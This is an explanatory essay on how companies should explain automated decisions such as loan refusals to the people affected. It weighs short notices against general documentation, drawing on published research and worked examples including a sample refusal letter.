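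Suppose the lender uses a complicated model and publishes a simple rule that gives the right result for 950 of 1,000 applicants. Then 100 applicants ask for an explanation, including 40 of the 50 for whom the rule is wrong. The lender could truthfully advertise the rule as 95% accurate, although it would mislead 40% of the people who asked. Edwards and Veale knew of no research on how often this happens.

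### Remembering it or finding it again

Even pathologists who used an AI assistant for eight weeks often didn't mention a key part of its introduction when asked afterwards what had been valuable. Dana has less reason to remember anything, because she applies for one loan and may never use the lender's website again. Kelley and Woodruff's plan suits Britni better, because she publishes routes regularly and has many chances to learn something from Navigator.

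Even years of frequent use may not teach people how a system works, though. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible AI engineering, describes a 2015 study in which 62% of Facebook users did not know that the site chose which posts to show them. Some had blamed their friends for leaving them out. The users were surprised and angry when they learned the truth, but they later used the site more actively and felt more in control. General knowledge about a system can evidently benefit its users.

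People who forget what they read can look it up, provided they know it exists. Few people visit help pages and registers unprompted, so a company that moves information out of a notice has to link to it from the notice, preferably to the exact paragraph.

### Enough left to contest the decision

Kelley and Woodruff want notices to equip people to act, for example by letting them contest a suspension. But the company decides what is critical, and it may be tempted to treat very little as critical because appeals cost it money.

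A company could test its notices on old decisions that turned out to be wrong by checking whether the person could have found the mistake from the notice alone. Emil could have found his if his letter mentioned a missed payment. A mistake in something that raised the score is easier to miss. Suppose Dana earns 55,000 euros but the lender recorded 46,000. Her income added 12 points, so a list of reasons for refusal would leave it out. The correct figure would add 30 points and bring her score to 581, enough for approval even before the lender recalculates her debt share. She can catch this mistake only if the letter shows every figure the lender used.

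In the experiments by Nahar and colleagues, writers often left out this kind of information. Although the second group knew their grade depended on following a written policy, only 20% reported which personal data the tool had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged people to report problems but didn't say how or where. Writers who leave these things out of documents with plenty of room may well leave them out of a short notice too.

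### Google's comments to NIST

In 2020, Google's researchers listed general material alongside explanations of single decisions. Google (2020) went further that October in its comments on NIST's draft principles, which called for reasons with every output. The company suggested that in some contexts it may be "more appropriate and meaningful" to explain how a system works in general instead. It gave model cards as an example, and said they can sometimes help users, customers, regulators and the public make better-informed decisions than explanations of specific outputs can.

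Google supported this with two examples. Someone who doesn't like a recommended film can scroll past it and may not care why the app chose it. The other example was GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion weights. It would be impossible to compute, for every answer, how all the weights combined to produce it, and nobody could understand the explanation.

The film example is convincing. Google PAIR likewise sees no benefit in explaining each time a phone camera adjusts to the light. The GPT-3 example is less convincing, because an explanation can be specific without being complete. Dana can learn that a debt share of 32% would have led to approval without seeing the model's weights, and an auditor can check whether that is true.

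A company that may give general documentation instead of reasons can avoid answering the person it refused. Dana and Emil would receive the same model card, although her refusal was correct under the lender's rules and his rested on a false record. Edwards and Veale made a related point three years earlier. They expected that individuals would usually need more than information about the model as a whole, because that information is identical for everybody. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, general documentation is not enough for many automated decisions in the EU, since people can demand to know what the company actually did with their data.

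Google accepted that systems that review loan applications may need explanations that follow NIST's principles more closely, and proposed that the effort should depend on the risk. In a more demanding example, Google PAIR says that a government that uses software to sentence criminals should disclose enough for a third party to reproduce the results.

Cases between films and loans are harder, and their outcome depends on who assesses the risk. Navigator might regard a suspended route as minor because it has thousands of others, but Britni has lost her best source of income on the app. Google would have to supply many of these explanations, so it has an interest in how regulators draw this line.

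Google also argued that when a system causes harm, an outside analysis of the output may do more for accountability than detailed explanations built into every product. This works for the Model-U crash, which prompted an investigation. It would not help Emil, because nobody investigates a refused loan until someone notices a mistake, and he would need an explanation to notice one.

### Whether individual explanations are a good remedy

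Edwards and Veale argue, more basically, that people harmed by an algorithm often want the harm undone, and an explanation doesn't undo it. Their example is Mario Costeja González, who went to court because a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had repaid long before. He wanted Google to remove the link and apparently had no interest in why its algorithm ranked the page so high. Edwards and Veale still accept that an explanation can help someone overturn a refusal of credit.

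They also fear a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation looks like protection but gives people little of it. They compare it with consent to privacy policies. People tick a box without reading the terms or having any chance to negotiate them, and the company gains a legal basis for using their data. Similarly, most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation of an algorithm. In a follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) called the danger "an illusion of remedy" and asked whether people should have a right to better decisions instead.

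In 2017 they recommended making more use of other parts of the GDPR, including the rights to have data erased or moved to another company, impact assessments, and certification schemes. With certification, experts check a system so that individuals don't have to, much as people rely on a solicitor's qualifications without knowing the law.

*Slave to the Algorithm* acknowledges the limits of these alternatives. Removing one person's data from a model will rarely change what the model does, and consumers who don't switch energy supplier are unlikely to compare algorithms. None of the alternatives would have got Emil his loan, because a certified lender can still receive a false record from a credit agency, and Emil has to know about the record before he can have it corrected.

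The point about time and expertise is stronger, but it applies even more to the broader forms of explanation. Dana can read a notice by opening a letter, but to use a help page, a model card or an audit, she has to suspect that it exists, find it, and work out what it means for her. If Edwards and Veale are right about how little time and expertise people have, a company should be reluctant to move information people need to places where they have to look for it. Moving material that only experts can use does less harm, because auditors and campaigners are paid to look for it.

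Kelley and Woodruff say they broadly agree with such critiques and want to get as much out of explanations as possible. The two pairs of authors therefore disagree mainly about how much effort explanations deserve compared with other remedies.

### Experiments that compare or combine forms

Several experiments have compared explanations of single outputs with descriptions of the whole system. *Slave to the Algorithm* cites an early one by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1987), in which people did a search task with a computer's help. Explanations tied to their own case seemed to help them far more than general ones did, even when both contained the same amount of information.

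Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested whether people benefit from having both general and specific explanations. Thirty researchers had up to 15 minutes to make a system's recommendations of computer science papers as relevant as possible. The general explanation listed the 80 terms that most influenced the recommendations, and the specific explanation listed the two to four terms behind a single recommendation. Half the participants tried each kind separately, and the other half had both together.

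People who had both the general and the specific explanation were more confident that they could explain how the system should change than people who had only the general one (p = 0.015) or only the specific one (p = 0.030). However, the researchers tested many hypotheses, and no result remained significant after they corrected for this. A second experiment with 30 people also suggested that having both explanations was best for this purpose. But people with only the general explanation seemed to spot bad recommendations and missing papers more efficiently, so adding an explanation can make people less efficient at some tasks.

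Radensky and colleagues also found signs that each kind of explanation affects what people want from the other. When participants could adjust the system through the general list, they preferred specific explanations limited to the most important terms. Without that list, they wanted more variety, probably because the terms were their only way to give the system feedback. If this holds for other products, companies need to design their notices and general material together. Nine of the 30 participants forgot the specific explanations or seldom used them, while only one hardly used the general list. The screen layout may have been part of the reason.

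For refusals, the most relevant comparison is how different explanations affect people's judgements of fairness. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of single decisions were better than general explanations at exposing cases where a model treated people inconsistently. General explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and tended to make it seem fairer. The paper suggests using general explanations to evaluate the model and explanations of single decisions to examine individual cases.

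This finding gives companies an awkward incentive to describe their systems in general terms. A lender that wants fewer complaints has a reason to do so, because applicants will think better of the system and notice fewer inconsistencies. If the lender measures success by customers' trust, the general description will look like the better explanation.

Different readers may also prefer different kinds of explanation. Radensky and colleagues cite a study in which novices trying to understand a model preferred explanations of single outputs, while experts preferred general ones. Dana is a novice and an auditor is an expert, so this finding supports giving applicants specific reasons and auditors general documentation.

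All these comparisons concern an explanation's scope. In the experiments by Radensky and colleagues, people could open both kinds of explanation on the same screen, so the results can't show what happens when the general part comes a week earlier. None of these experiments compared a full notice with a short notice plus an earlier introduction, which is the comparison most needed to test Kelley and Woodruff's plan.

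### Gaming and trade secrets

A company may want to keep information out of a notice or off a public page because people could exploit it. *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of an applicant who temporarily puts money in her account because she knows the lender's model checks the balance. The chapter's preferred solution is to choose inputs that cause the outcome. For example, students who try to game a grading system that rewards real work still have to do that work.

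Edwards and Veale think companies exaggerate the danger of disclosing a system's rules. If a system works only while its rules stay secret, people with money and influence have probably found them out already. This argument is persuasive for loans and benefits, but less so for spam filters, which often have to rely on words that a spammer can easily change.

Keeping the formula off the help page doesn't protect it if Dana and Goran can work it out by comparing letters that show the points for each input.

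| Input | Dana | Goran | What they can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46,000 euros, +12 | 40,000 euros, 0 | 2 points per 1,000 euros |
| Debt share | 38%, −24 | 44%, −42 | 3 points per percentage point |
| Missed payments | 1, −25 | 2, −50 | 25 points each |

Anyone who assumes that the formula only adds and subtracts can work out all of it from two letters. Edwards and Veale argued that explanations of single outputs seldom expose a trade secret, because outsiders could use them to reconstruct only how the model treats people similar to the recipients. That is true of complicated models but not of the one Dana's lender uses. The lender would give away less by stating only her figures and one change that would have led to approval. She could then check her file and plan her next application, but she couldn't check the arithmetic.

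### Privacy, cost and upkeep

Some explanations reveal other people's data. Edwards and Veale describe one way to explain a single output, which is to show a person the most similar cases in the training data. In a small town, Dana might recognise a borrower who has two children and the same income as her, and learn that he failed to repay. A general description of the training data would avoid this. A notice can also expose Dana's own data if the words "missed payment" appear on her locked phone where colleagues can see them, so the lender might send only an alert and show the reasons after she logs in.

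Many developers lack the skills to write either general material or notices well, though general material looks like less work because a company writes it once, while a notice has to work for every applicant. Nahar and colleagues set a task of about eight hours, and almost every participant found it difficult to write clearly. One complained that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documentation. Stricter grading made participants follow more of the policy's rules but didn't make the documents much easier to understand.

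One improvement under the stricter rules was that writers more often explained what a result meant for the people using the tool, especially in the handbooks. Of the handbooks, 24% still discussed the model without its setting, compared with 79% of the handouts. Having to describe risks and reporting procedures seems to have made writers think about more than the model.

The more places a company explains something, the more places it has to update. Suppose the lender raises its threshold to 590, and the old figure appears in the letter template, the application page, the online calculator, the help page and the loan officers' instructions. If each has a 95% chance of being correct a week later, independently of the others, the chance that all five are correct is:

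0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

There is almost a one-in-four chance that somebody reads the wrong threshold. The lender can avoid this by storing the figure in one place and having all five documents take it from there. That is easy for a number but harder for a sentence about the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

### Placing the lender's information

Suppose applicants spend 20 seconds on the refusal letter and read 200 words a minute. They will read about 67 words. Suppose also that 40% of applicants read the introduction on the application page, and 30% of those still remember a given fact from it when the lender refuses them. The fact then reaches 12% of refused applicants:

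0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

All these figures are assumptions, so it is worth seeing how much the result depends on them.

| Read the introduction | Of those, remember the fact | Know it when refused |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% |

Even with twice as many readers and twice the rate of remembering, most refused applicants would not know the fact. A link in the letter helps somewhat. In the first row, 12% know the fact without a link. If a quarter of the other 88% follow the link and find the fact, the total rises to 34%.

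Whether 34% is acceptable depends on the fact being explained. Little harm follows if two-thirds of refused applicants never learn how the lender makes money, but most mistaken refusals will stand if the same share never learn that they can appeal. The right to appeal therefore has to stay in the letter, even though it is the same for everyone and so looks like something the lender could explain in advance.

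Three items from Kelley and Woodruff's 22-item rubric appear in the table below, with other information that the lender has to place.

| Information | What an applicant loses by not knowing it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The figures used and their effect | The chance to spot a mistake | Letter |
| How to appeal, and by when | The appeal itself | Letter |
| Whether people monitor or override the system (rubric) | A reason to think an appeal is worthwhile | A few words in the letter, details on the help page |
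| How the system marks low-quality results (rubric) | A warning that her data may be missing or old | Help page, and the letter if it applies to her |
| How the lender makes money (rubric) | Some context, but nothing she needs for an appeal | Help page |
| The full formula | The means to try other figures | Application page and help page |
| Approval rates by group | Evidence of possible discrimination | Published audit, with a link from the help page |

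Dana's letter could then read:

"We refused your application because it scored 563 and needed 580. Scores start at 600. Your income of 46,000 euros added 12 points, your debt share of 38% took off 24, and one missed payment took off 25. A debt share of 32% would have been enough. If a figure is wrong or you disagree, you can reply by 30 June and a person will review it. You can also read how we score applications."

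The letter is 67 words long, including a four-word link at the end. Numbers may take longer to read than words, so some people would need more than 20 seconds. But the letter contains every figure the lender used, and a letter like it could help Emil, or Dana if the lender had the wrong income on file, find the mistake in their case.

The letter has no room left, so adding anything means cutting something else. Suppose Dana's payment record is out of date and the lender needs to add a seven-word warning, "Your payment record is 14 months old." The warning has to replace the nine-word sentence about a debt share of 32%, because she needs it before 30 June. The debt sentence can move to the linked page, because it helps her more with her next application than with this appeal and she can still use it after that date.

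The lender should replace the assumptions with measurements as soon as it can. It could phone 100 refused applicants a week after their letters arrive and ask them why it refused them, which figures it used and how they can appeal. If only 50 can explain how to appeal, the lender should rewrite the letter's sentence about appeals or move it to the top before adding anything about the model.

The same method gives a different result for Britni. In her kayak she may have five seconds, enough to read about 17 words. Navigator can use 14: "We hid Marshy Inlet Trek because boaters reported a submerged cable. Tap to appeal." When she publishes a route, Navigator can explain how it weighs boaters' reports, and again when she publishes the next one. She can read the full statement of reasons once she is ashore.
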